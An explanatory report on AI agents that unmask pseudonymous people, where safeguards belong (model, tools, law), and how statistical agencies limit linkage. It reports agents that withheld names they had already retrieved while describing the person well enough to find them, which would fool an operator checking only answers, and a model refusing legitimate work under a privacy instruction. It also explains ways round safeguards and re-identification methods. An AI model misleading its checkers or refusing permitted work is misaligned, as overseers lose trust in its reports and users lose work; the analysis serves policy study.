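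### Changing the text or the instructions

Wen and Li also used their sample of 143 transcripts to compare ways of hiding the speaker's identity. A standard method, using software to mask names and other predefined types of identifier, reduced the average accuracy of 12 configurations at naming the speaker from 75.1% to 62.0%. In 85.3% of the transcripts, at least one configuration still named the speaker. Replacing identifying facts with false ones of the same kind lowered the average to 34.2% but made the transcripts untrue.

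Real interviews gave a similar result. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 Anthropic interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified. After standard masking, three models with web search still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. The researchers then had a language model find and rewrite the revealing passages, testing the result as it went. This left between zero and seven speakers identifiable and kept roughly three quarters of the information the researchers judged useful for research. A publisher can do this before releasing a transcript, but it doesn't help with pages that are already public.

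The largest average drop in accuracy, from 75.1% to 21.6%, came from an instruction to the model not to identify anyone or help others do so. Results varied widely between models, and the answers alone do not show what the agents had found.

| Configuration | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Name in search results, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning | 95.1% | 0.0% | 18% |
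| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0% | 38.5% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stopped naming people, but Gemini still retrieved the name in most cases. Across all configurations, 37% of the responses that withheld the name came from agents that had already retrieved it. 58% of the responses that withheld the name still described the person, often by job, employer and field of research. In one case, the description was detailed enough to serve as a search query for the name. An operator who checked only the final answers for a name would count all of these responses as successes.

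The instruction also makes models worse at the task, as Ko and colleagues found when they tested a similar one. For ordinary analysis, it reduced unrequested linkage by Claude 4.5 from 77% to 7%, and the score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked for a particular person's record, Claude 4.5's linkage fell from 98% to 3%, but its task score dropped from 0.99 to 0.45 because it refused legitimate parts of the work along with the match. GPT-5's linkage fell from 85% to 2% on the same kind of request, and its task score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

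An instruction works only if whoever sets up the agent includes it, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Even a developer's own safeguards can depend on the product. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they sent the same task through an API.

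### How far the results reach

These experiments support the view that retrieval is a bottleneck, since search helped all four models that Wen and Li tested with and without it. They also show that a more capable model gets more out of the same records or search service, and that a model that learned more about people in training needs search less. The contributions of model and tool overlap, so no single percentage describes the tool's share. None of the experiments compared different search services using the same model.

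The success rates are weak evidence about the general public. Everyone in AgentDoxx had introduced themselves online and had a web page about them, and the facts in the transcripts came from those pages, so the search tool usually had something to find. The r/IAmA posts may also have been in the models' training data, which would raise the scores without search. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders or chief executives made up 350 of the 822 people. On average, a configuration named 51% of the professors with high confidence but only 6% of the actors, perhaps because a professor's research topics point to one person while a film credit is shared by a whole cast.

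Agents succeeded much less often with people who had not been chosen for their online presence. When Wen and Li ran an agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks. More people may be identifiable, because Wen and Li used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and had no list of correct names to show whom it missed. Ko and colleagues gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories that AOL, an internet company, had released in 2006, and confirmed ten identities. But they had picked those 40 from about 1.6 million because the histories repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests.

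*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) is a small study of 43 volunteers in Switzerland who were not selected by their online presence. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone location data around each person's real home and workplace. An agent received only the coordinates and looked for the person in public sources, including directories and a federal register of buildings. It correctly named 18 of the 43 and gave one wrong name. Those 18 were 72% of the 25 people the researchers had judged identifiable from their own web searches. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes.

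Thees and colleagues did not test the model without its tools or measure how long a person would take. The model probably could not have named most of these volunteers from memory, though, because the clues were ordinary addresses. The agent did better with people listed in a public residential register, which suggests that its success depended heavily on the available records. In 2007, Krumm tried a similar task with a simple address lookup and named about 5% of 172 drivers. Many of the drivers' addresses were not listed in the directory.

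The nurse is probably more like these volunteers than like the conference reviewers. The hospital and the rowing club list the nurse's name, but the nurse has published little under it, so a model without search would have little to recall. Restricting search or directories could remove most of an agent's ability to identify such a person. For people with a larger public record, AgentDoxx suggests that models like Kimi K3 would still make about half of their successful identifications despite such controls.

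## What is the case for controlling the model itself?

Restricting search does not stop a model from giving a name it can produce without searching. That is one reason to put safeguards on the model instead, and most AI companies and lawmakers have started there.

### Reasons to start with the model

Regulators have far fewer models to watch than uses of them, and can easily tell which companies to ask for test results. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, costs so much to train that only a few companies do it, while anyone who can write a short program can connect a model to a search engine. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that the companies that train frontier models have become the main place for safety work. When Representative Scott Franklin backed a bill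 on frontier models in July 2026, he praised it for "focusing only on the handful of companies" that build the most advanced ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A safeguard in the model also reaches the products that other companies build on it. If a developer trains its model to refuse when a user asks who is behind a pseudonym, apps that use the model will tend to refuse too. Thousands of companies may sell such apps, and most of them will never have thought about pseudonyms. A rule on one search company, by contrast, affects only that company's users.

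Tools also help a weak model less. With the same search service, Kimi K3 named more than twice as many speakers as the older GPT-4.1 Mini in one AgentDoxx sample. Keeping the strongest models away from people who would misuse them therefore limits what those people can do with a search engine.

Some dangerous abilities may need no tools. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote more than half of a set of anonymous conference reviews without looking anything up. That test involved no search company or identity service to regulate, only the model and whoever ran it. The same would apply to a model that could recite dangerous technical knowledge from its training.

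In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort the ways developers can control a model into three layers. In the nurse's case, the developer could leave forum archives out of the training data, so that the model learns less about who writes what. It could adjust the model's parameters until the model refuses to unmask people or loses the ability. Or it could add filters that check requests, answers and actions while the model runs. Siddiqui and colleagues want these controls to set hard limits that hold even when a user tries to get round them. They distinguish this from alignment, which they say often depends on context and preferences.

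The filters are outside the model's parameters, though the model's provider usually runs them. In an agent, a filter on actions may inspect the same tool calls as a control at the point where components are combined, so the two approaches partly overlap.

The largest developers have written safety frameworks that tie such controls to tests. A developer typically names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. It tests new models for these capabilities before release and adds safeguards if a model comes close to having them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, has described the safeguards its members use or are researching, including methods for limiting what a model can do, classifiers (separate programs that flag harmful requests or answers) and user monitoring. The Forum calls the field "nascent"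 and documents the known limitations of each approach.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, including by trying to break its safeguards, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

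The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. This threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, and it doesn't change when somebody connects the finished model to a search engine.

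Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly decide what counts as compliance. A provider chooses when to stop testing and which results to treat as conclusive, and it does not have to identify these as choices it made.

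California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not require the state to approve models. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), presented the law as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

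SB 53 also briefly addresses combinations. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model working with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to that harm. This is sensible if the model was incidental, but could be hard to apply to an agent that needed every component. In any case, naming one nurse falls far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.

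The United States has no comparable federal statute. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and this review already has some force in practice. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says this formalised a practice of government approval. In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public and durable framework in law (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026, from Senator Gillibrand's office).

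Three bills before Congress would go further, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
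| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have counted theft of a model's parameters and deception of its developer as critical safety incidents, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). A rule on search tools would do little about either. The SAFE AI Act, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would require tests before a company uses a model internally. The company's own staff may be the first to use a new model, with tools that no outsider supplies, so the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach at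 that stage. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### What a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that a request often contains nothing to show whether it is harmful. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment.

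Suppose a user asks a model to write a message to a colleague about an urgent project deadline. The message should tell the colleague to open a link, which the user will add later. The link could lead to a shared document or, if the user is a criminal, to a fake login page that records passwords. The model sees the same request in both cases.

If the model receives 1,000 such requests and five come from criminals, refusing them all stops the five but also blocks 995 ordinary emails. Refusing one in five at random on average stops one criminal and blocks 199 ordinary users. Better training won't improve this ratio, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. An email scanner at the recipient's company can do better because it has the link and can check where it leads.

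Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biological weapons. They say most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and conclude that a model guaranteed never to help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. In 2024 they also claimed that information on creating pathogens was already easy to find online, but this does not establish how much help a far stronger model could give with the laboratory work.

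They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves, since a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture agreed. They still think refusing to produce any nude images is worthwhile, because people would lose much less from that than from a ban on emails.

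After that correction, the dispute is about whether refusing prevents enough harm to justify what lawful users lose. In the phishing example, refusing every request is worthwhile only if the harm from one phishing email outweighs the benefit of 199 ordinary ones, and only if the criminal could not easily write the email some other way. A model-level refusal makes more sense when nearly everyone who makes the request means harm, or when lawful users lose little by it.

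Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with many of the points he is replying to, but says that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thinks choosing the right place takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. For example, a developer could address phishing by scanning links and leaving the model free to write emails, but still train the model to refuse requests for sexual images of children.

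Requests to name the person behind a pseudonym fall between requests for emails and requests for nude images in how often they have a legitimate purpose. A journalist may need to check a source, or a user may want to know whether someone is impersonating a friend. But far fewer people need this than need help with emails, so a developer could reasonably train a model to refuse. A privacy instruction stopped some models from naming people in the AgentDoxx tests.

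But the user can leave out the account's pseudonym and list only the clues, asking the model to find a nurse who studied part-time, works in a children's hospital and coaches rowing. That request looks like a search for an old classmate. To be sure of stopping it, the model would have to refuse to find anyone from a description.

Agents have partly weakened the argument about missing context. The nurse's agent reads the forum posts, finds the name and writes the message, so its model has much more context than a chatbot that receives a single request for an email. But a careful user can split the work by having one agent find the name and another, perhaps from a different company, send the message.

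A company that runs its own model can also review an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because a reviewer has hundreds of requests to examine and may know about an attack that has already happened. This is an advantage of controlling access to a model, though it relies on the provider's records, not the model's training.

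They also want to keep testing models, but for early warning, so that others have time to prepare defences. They doubt that developers have much incentive to build the strongest possible attacks in these tests, since a developer that finds a dangerous use it cannot prevent would have to admit this or not release the model. The US bills partly address this concern by having outsiders do the testing.

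### Improvements that come after the test

Even a determined outside tester can examine only what exists before release. Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain why this is a growing problem. Model-level governance is based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. If so, a developer can test the finished model and rely on the result. But Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of "non-model gains", their term for improvements that come from elsewhere.

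Inference gain comes from giving a model more computation while it answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and combine them. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used such a technique to make Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform on par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. Inference gain makes test results harder to interpret because the tester has to decide how much computation to allow, and a user with more computation may get a better result. It also makes weaker models more useful to an attacker, who may then not need to break the safeguards on a stronger one.

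Systems gain comes from the tools, instructions and other software around the model. One example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. After release, an outsider may find a better arrangement of tools than any the developer tried. A company can keep its model's parameters secret, but once someone publishes a good arrangement of tools, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues add that most systems do not make a model much more capable, so developers can still learn a good deal from tests with standard tools.

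Asset gain comes from things that the developer and testers do not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Testers can't find out what a model would do with an asset they lack. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, but say the gain from restricted assets is very hard to estimate. Asset gain is a narrower problem than systems gain in one way, because few people hold such assets.

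AgentDoxx measured two of these gains, an inference gain from longer reasoning and a systems gain from web search. Both were easy to foresee, and a developer could test its model with web search and high reasoning effort before releasing it. The serious gap in such testing is that it can't cover tools or techniques nobody has thought of yet.

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model, before anyone adds tools or extra computation, is still the main constraint. Many impressive demonstrations of what these additions can do, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Their analysis partly supports the objection, since they say complex systems can benefit more when the model inside them is better. They reply that the most advanced capabilities may well stay at the frontier, but that more people will be able to do dangerous things as cheaper models improve.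 This is a good answer for tasks that don't need the best model, but controlling frontier models remains very effective for tasks that weaker models can't do even with the best tools.

They want model-level governance "complemented rather than replaced", and suggest ways to improve it. For example, a tester could ask what a person with a given budget and amount of time could get a model to do, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. Developers could also retest released models when new techniques appear. They also discuss measures beyond the model: duties for companies that build unusually capable systems, controls on what agents may do, and monitoring by cloud providers.

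Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved to other companies. But the paper acknowledges that regulators would struggle to identify the important systems among a very large number, and that monitoring customers' use of cloud computers raises legal, technical and commercial problems. It argues for preparing these measures now because developing them would take time if model-level governance failed.

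### Models that anyone can download

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on the developer or another company running the model, but users can run an open-weight model themselves. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit group of companies and researchers, explains that people can fine-tune an open model (train it further) to get round its safeguards. Many open models also run on fairly cheap hardware, where the developer can't monitor how people use them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't recall the copies.

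This matters less if open models are much weaker than closed ones. Goemans and colleagues say that model-level governance largely depends on closed models keeping their lead. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. So when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its safeguards may delay the spread of that ability by months. A software company could use those months to fix flaws the closed model had found. The delay is less useful to someone who posts under a pseudonym, because their old posts will still be online when an open model catches up.

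The size of the lead also depends on the task. In AgentDoxx, where models could search the web, two open-weight models did about as well as the best closed ones. In the test on conference reviews, where models worked from memory, the only open-weight model named about a tenth as many authors as Fable 5.2. The tests and the models differed, and the open-weight model in the review test may not have been the best available. Still, one likely reason for the contrast is that search supplies facts that a weaker model never learned. If so, safeguards on closed models would do more to prevent identification from memory than through search.

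Before publishing a model's parameters, a developer can still test the model, decide not to release it, or remove dangerous material from the training data. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce that risk, even when the models are open. It exempts other open models from some documentation duties. Removing dangerous training data is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a user downloads the model, because it doesn't rely on refusals, which the user could train away. But if the missing facts are on the web, a user can give the model a search engine to look them up.

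The law can also reach some people who run open models. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. The largest open models need more computing power than most individuals own, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could keep records and suspend accounts. The rule would not cover someone who runs a smaller model on a home computer, but that person might still need an outside search service to find the nurse.

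## What has statistical disclosure control shown about limiting linkage?

To protect the nurse, a search service would have to decide which queries to answer. Statistical agencies have made similar decisions for decades, because people constantly ask them for figures drawn from confidential records.

### Why approving each question separately fails

Suppose an agency holds the incomes of the 20 residents of a street and never reports an average for fewer than ten people. Somebody asks for the average income of all 20 residents, which is $50,000, and then for the average of the 19 who don't own a boat, which is $48,000. Both requests obey the rule, and each answer alone reveals little about any resident. But the 20 incomes add up to $1,000,000 and the 19 add up to $912,000, so the boat owner earns $88,000.

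Someone can work out one resident's income by comparing the average for a group with the average for the same group without that resident. Statisticians call this differencing. Raising the minimum group size doesn't prevent it, because averages for 2,000 residents and for 1,999 of them also work. A statistical agency could keep a record of past questions and refuse any that would complete such a pair, but an attacker can use a larger set of questions instead. For example, the combined incomes of A and B, of B and C, and of A and C are enough to work out all three incomes. Two people can also ask one question each and compare answers.

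Refusing to answer a question can itself reveal confidential information. Suppose a statistical agency has reported that the highest income among A, B and C is $90,000, and someone then asks for the highest income among A and B. If A or B earns $90,000, the agency can safely answer. If neither does, an answer would reveal that C earns $90,000, but so would a refusal, because the agency refuses only in that case. To avoid this, the agency has to decide whether to refuse without looking at the incomes, so it will also refuse some questions it could have answered safely.

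Rules about whole files have a similar weakness. Under a rule called k-anonymity, each record must share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. *The Curse of Dimensionality*, an article from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, notes that several files can each meet this rule but fail it when combined. For example, one hospital's file might show that its patients in their thirties from a certain town have asthma, diabetes or flu, while another hospital's file shows cancer, diabetes or a fracture for the same group. Anyone who knows that a neighbour in this group went to both hospitals with the same complaint can infer that it was diabetes.

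### How many accurate answers are too many?

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an agency cannot solve this problem just by making its answers slightly wrong. In their model, each of n people has a secret that is either 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain disease. The agency reports how many people in any group have a 1, but each answer may be wrong by up to E.

Suppose an attacker gets an answer for every possible group. The attacker lists every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to the n people and discards any that disagrees with an answer by more than E. The true assignment remains, perhaps along with others. For the group of people whose true value is 0, the agency's answer is at most E, so a remaining assignment can wrongly give a 1 to at most 2E of them. By the same reasoning, it can wrongly give a 0 to at most 2E of the people whose true value is 1. Any remaining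 assignment is therefore wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and answers off by up to ten, the attacker gets at least 960 people right.

Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, the number of people, an attacker can recover nearly all the secrets by asking about random groups. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than n, whereas asking about every group would be impossible even for 1,000 people, who form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. For a million people, the square root is 1,000, so an agency that answers enough of these questions, each to within a few dozen, has in effect published almost every record.

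The theorem shows that the danger depends on the number and accuracy of all the answers together, so no check on a single answer can measure it. The theorem doesn't prove that any particular set of official tables is unsafe, because those tables don't describe random groups.

### A running budget

Nissim and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. An agency that uses it adds random noise to each answer and keeps a running total of how much its answers could have revealed about any one person, so it doesn't have to recognise dangerous combinations of questions.

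The definition compares two versions of the data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. M is the agency's randomised way of answering, and S is any set of possible answers. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε (epsilon) means that the answers would have been almost as likely if one person's record had been different. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make an answer at most 1.105 times as likely.

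The limits for separate answers multiply, so the epsilons add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 1, and their combined limit is 1.105 to the tenth power, or about 2.72. Suppose an observer knows everybody's record except one person's, and thinks that person is 50% likely to have a disease. After all ten answers, the observer can be at most 73% sure either way. An observer who initially put the chance of disease at 1% could raise that estimate to at most 2.7%.

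This limit holds whatever questions are asked and whatever else the observer knows. It also holds if ten people ask one question each, provided the agency counts all their questions against the same budget. For long series of questions, mathematicians have found tighter limits than the simple sum. But earlier answers stay public, so the budget never refills. Once it runs out, the agency must stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions about individuals from general findings. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, people learn something about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study.

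The protection reduces accuracy, as the street example shows. Suppose the agency caps incomes at $200,000, so that one resident can change the total by at most that much. At ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of $2 million to the total. This changes the average income of the 20 residents by about $100,000, which hides the boat owner but makes the answer useless. In a town of 20,000 people, the same noise changes the average by only about $100.

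### Controlling who may link records, and where

Agencies also give selected researchers access to detailed records that the agencies would never publish. The researchers use a research data centre, which may be a locked room or a remote connection to the agency's computers. Many agencies plan this access with the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s.

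| Part of the framework | What the agency asks | Typical control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use? | A committee reviews the application |
| Safe people | Will the researcher follow the rules? | Training, a signed undertaking and penalties |
| Safe settings | Could data leave the room, or other data come in? | No internet access and no copying |
| Safe data | What could the records themselves reveal? | Names removed, ages grouped, columns dropped |
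| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal somebody? | Staff check every table before release |

"Safe" is a matter of degree, and a strong control in one row can make up for a weak one in another. The publisher of a file on a public website can't control projects, people or settings, so it has to remove far more detail. Data used in a locked room can keep more detail because the researcher can't bring in a list of names to match against it.

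### One linkage project, from application to table

In a hypothetical project, a researcher wants to know whether nurses who work nights are more likely to be admitted to hospital with heart disease. An employers' register of nurses records the shifts and a health department's file of hospital admissions records the diagnoses, so somebody has to link the two.

The researcher applies to both organisations. A committee asks whether the project is lawful, whether the public would benefit and whether the researcher needs every column requested. The researcher has asked for dates of birth, but the committee offers five-year age bands, which are precise enough for a study of heart disease. The researcher then takes a course on confidentiality and signs an undertaking. In the United States, anyone who works with confidential Census Bureau records takes an oath, and can be jailed for up to five years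 and fined up to $250,000 for disclosing them.

The matching follows the separation principle, under which the people who match identities don't see the content of the records, and the people who analyse the content don't see the identities. Australian government agencies and SAIL, a databank of health records in Wales, use this principle.

The register's staff give each record an arbitrary number and split the file in two. One part, with the numbers, names, birth dates and addresses, goes to a separate team called the linkage unit. The other part, with the numbers and shifts, goes to the research data centre. The health department does the same with its admissions. The linkage unit works out which records belong to the same person and sends the centre a list of paired numbers. The centre uses this list to join shifts to diagnoses, then replaces the numbers with new ones that have no meaning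 outside the project.

| Who | Sees names | Sees shifts | Sees diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of nurses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health department | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linkage unit | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher | No | Yes | Yes |

The linkage unit still learns which nurses have been in hospital, which would be sensitive if the file came from, say, a psychiatric clinic. It also has less evidence for matching records. If two nurses share a name and a birth date, their shifts might show that one was at work while the other was in hospital, but the unit can't see the shifts. The separation principle doesn't stop the researcher from recognising a colleague from an unusual combination of age, workplace and illness, so the project also relies on the researcher's undertaking.

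Finally, the researcher asks to take out a table of nurses admitted with heart disease.

| | Day shifts | Night shifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North hospital | 31 | 4 | 35 |
| South hospital | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Total | 59 | 26 | 85 |

Suppose the centre doesn't release counts below ten. The checker removes the 4, but a reader could recover it by subtracting 31 from 35. If the checker also removes the 31, a reader can recover it by subtracting 28 from the column total of 59. The checker would have to remove all four inner numbers. Dropping the split by hospital and releasing only the bottom row is simpler and still answers the researcher's question.

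The checker should also ask whether an earlier project released a table that differs from this one by a few nurses. A centre can check this only because it controls all the output it releases, but a person still can't compare each new table with thousands of old ones.

Approval often takes months, and a project that needs records from several organisations can wait more than a year. Rural communities may also have no secure facility nearby and no money to pay staff to use one, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

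### What has gone wrong

The best-known failures involve data released to the public. In 2016 Australia's health department published medical claims for about a tenth of the population, with patients' and doctors' identity numbers encrypted. Researchers at the University of Melbourne soon decrypted the doctors' numbers, and the department withdrew the file. The researchers later showed that a few known facts, such as the dates a woman gave birth, could single out a patient's record. Because the file had been on a public website, no one needed a committee's approval or access to a research centre to do this.

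It is harder to know how well research centres work, because a researcher who recognises a neighbour in the records and tells nobody leaves no trace. Even if no breaches were ever reported, that would be weak evidence that the centres work.

An agency can also misuse its own records. In 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, after a wartime law had lifted the usual ban on such disclosures. Controls that rely on a trusted custodian don't protect people from that custodian, or from a government that changes the rules.

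### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The most detailed test of an agency's protections is the US Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 census. The Bureau had protected the census mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. When it published individual records, it released only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables for single census blocks, some with just one resident, because it assumed that combining people into counts would protect them well enough.

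*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption was wrong. Its simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with only one resident. One table shows that the resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Combined, the tables give a full record that appears in none of them.

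For larger blocks, the researchers used software to find a set of individual records that would produce all the published counts. They then calculated how much any other set that fit those counts could differ from the first. If no other set fits, the records must match the Bureau's confidential file. The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and found only one possible set of records in 70% of inhabited blocks, which held 97 million people. An outsider could have done all of this, including the check for other possible sets, with published data alone.

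An earlier version of the test, which left out two tables on race, gave certain results for only 82.9 million people. Adding those tables exposed another 14.3 million. The Bureau's rules had allowed each of the 34 tables, so this is the differencing problem on a national scale.

The rebuilt records give only an age band for anyone over 21. They also match the file produced after swapping, so a record may describe a household that really lived elsewhere. The records have no names, so an attacker would still have to link them to a marketing database or a similar list to learn a named person's race and ethnicity.

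### The critics' reply

The Census Bureau's first description of the attack gave less detail and a higher figure. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), internal testing had shown that an attacker could re-identify more than 52 million people by linking census records to commercial data.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with random guessing. In that version of the test, 46.5% of the rebuilt records matched somebody on the right block in age, sex, race and ethnicity. But the average American lived on a block of about 250 people, where most combinations of age and sex occur by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated blocks of realistic sizes and found that a random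 age and sex matched someone 52.6% of the time. When they also assumed everyone had the block's most common race and ethnicity, they expected 40.9% of random guesses to match on all four.

One of the Bureau's own experiments also suggests that the matches did not depend on recovering real people's records. Before running the attack, the Bureau moved half of all households to different blocks, which should have greatly lowered the match rate if the matches had depended on those records. The rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%.

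These are good reasons to distrust the 52 million figure as a measure of what the tables revealed, but they don't show that the tables were safe. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves say that anyone can rearrange one key set of tables into individual records with almost perfectly accurate age bands, sexes and races. Most of the errors in the Bureau's early test came from guessing exact ages within five-year bands.

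Abowd and colleagues later used a measure that is much harder to match by guessing. They counted people who were the only person of their sex and age band on their block and whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common there, so guessing the most common would always be wrong for them. In blocks with only one possible answer, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. Chance doesn't explain this result, though it covers only about 1% of the population, far fewer than 52 million people.

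Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, made a different objection, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and each would attach different identities to the records. He was disputing the Bureau's worst-case estimate of 179 million re-identifications. *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post on the dispute, explains that this estimate assumes the attacker has the names and addresses in the confidential census file, which no outsider has. The 2023 paper answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits the tables. Nationally, it calculates that at most 20.1% of records could differ between reconstructions.

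The remaining disagreement is about how much harm an attack would do. Ruggles and Van Riper say that the census collects little sensitive information, and that an attacker could often get the same facts from voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that census tables also cover facts people may want to hide, such as a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more occupants than a lease allows. But they didn't try to rebuild households, so they haven't measured how often an attack would reveal those facts.

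### Differential privacy in the census, and the 2026 ban

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. It published exact state populations, which determine seats in Congress, but added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts. Early tests alarmed many users, and Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the method, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) recounts. The case ended without blocking it, and states across the country drew their maps with the noisy data. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued in 2025, but a court ruled that it had waited too long to challenge differential privacy. Its refiled case concerns a different statistical technique.

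On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" from all new statistical products of two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers differential privacy, swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). The Census Bureau may still coarsen data, for example by grouping ages or rounding numbers, and may withhold figures as a last resort.

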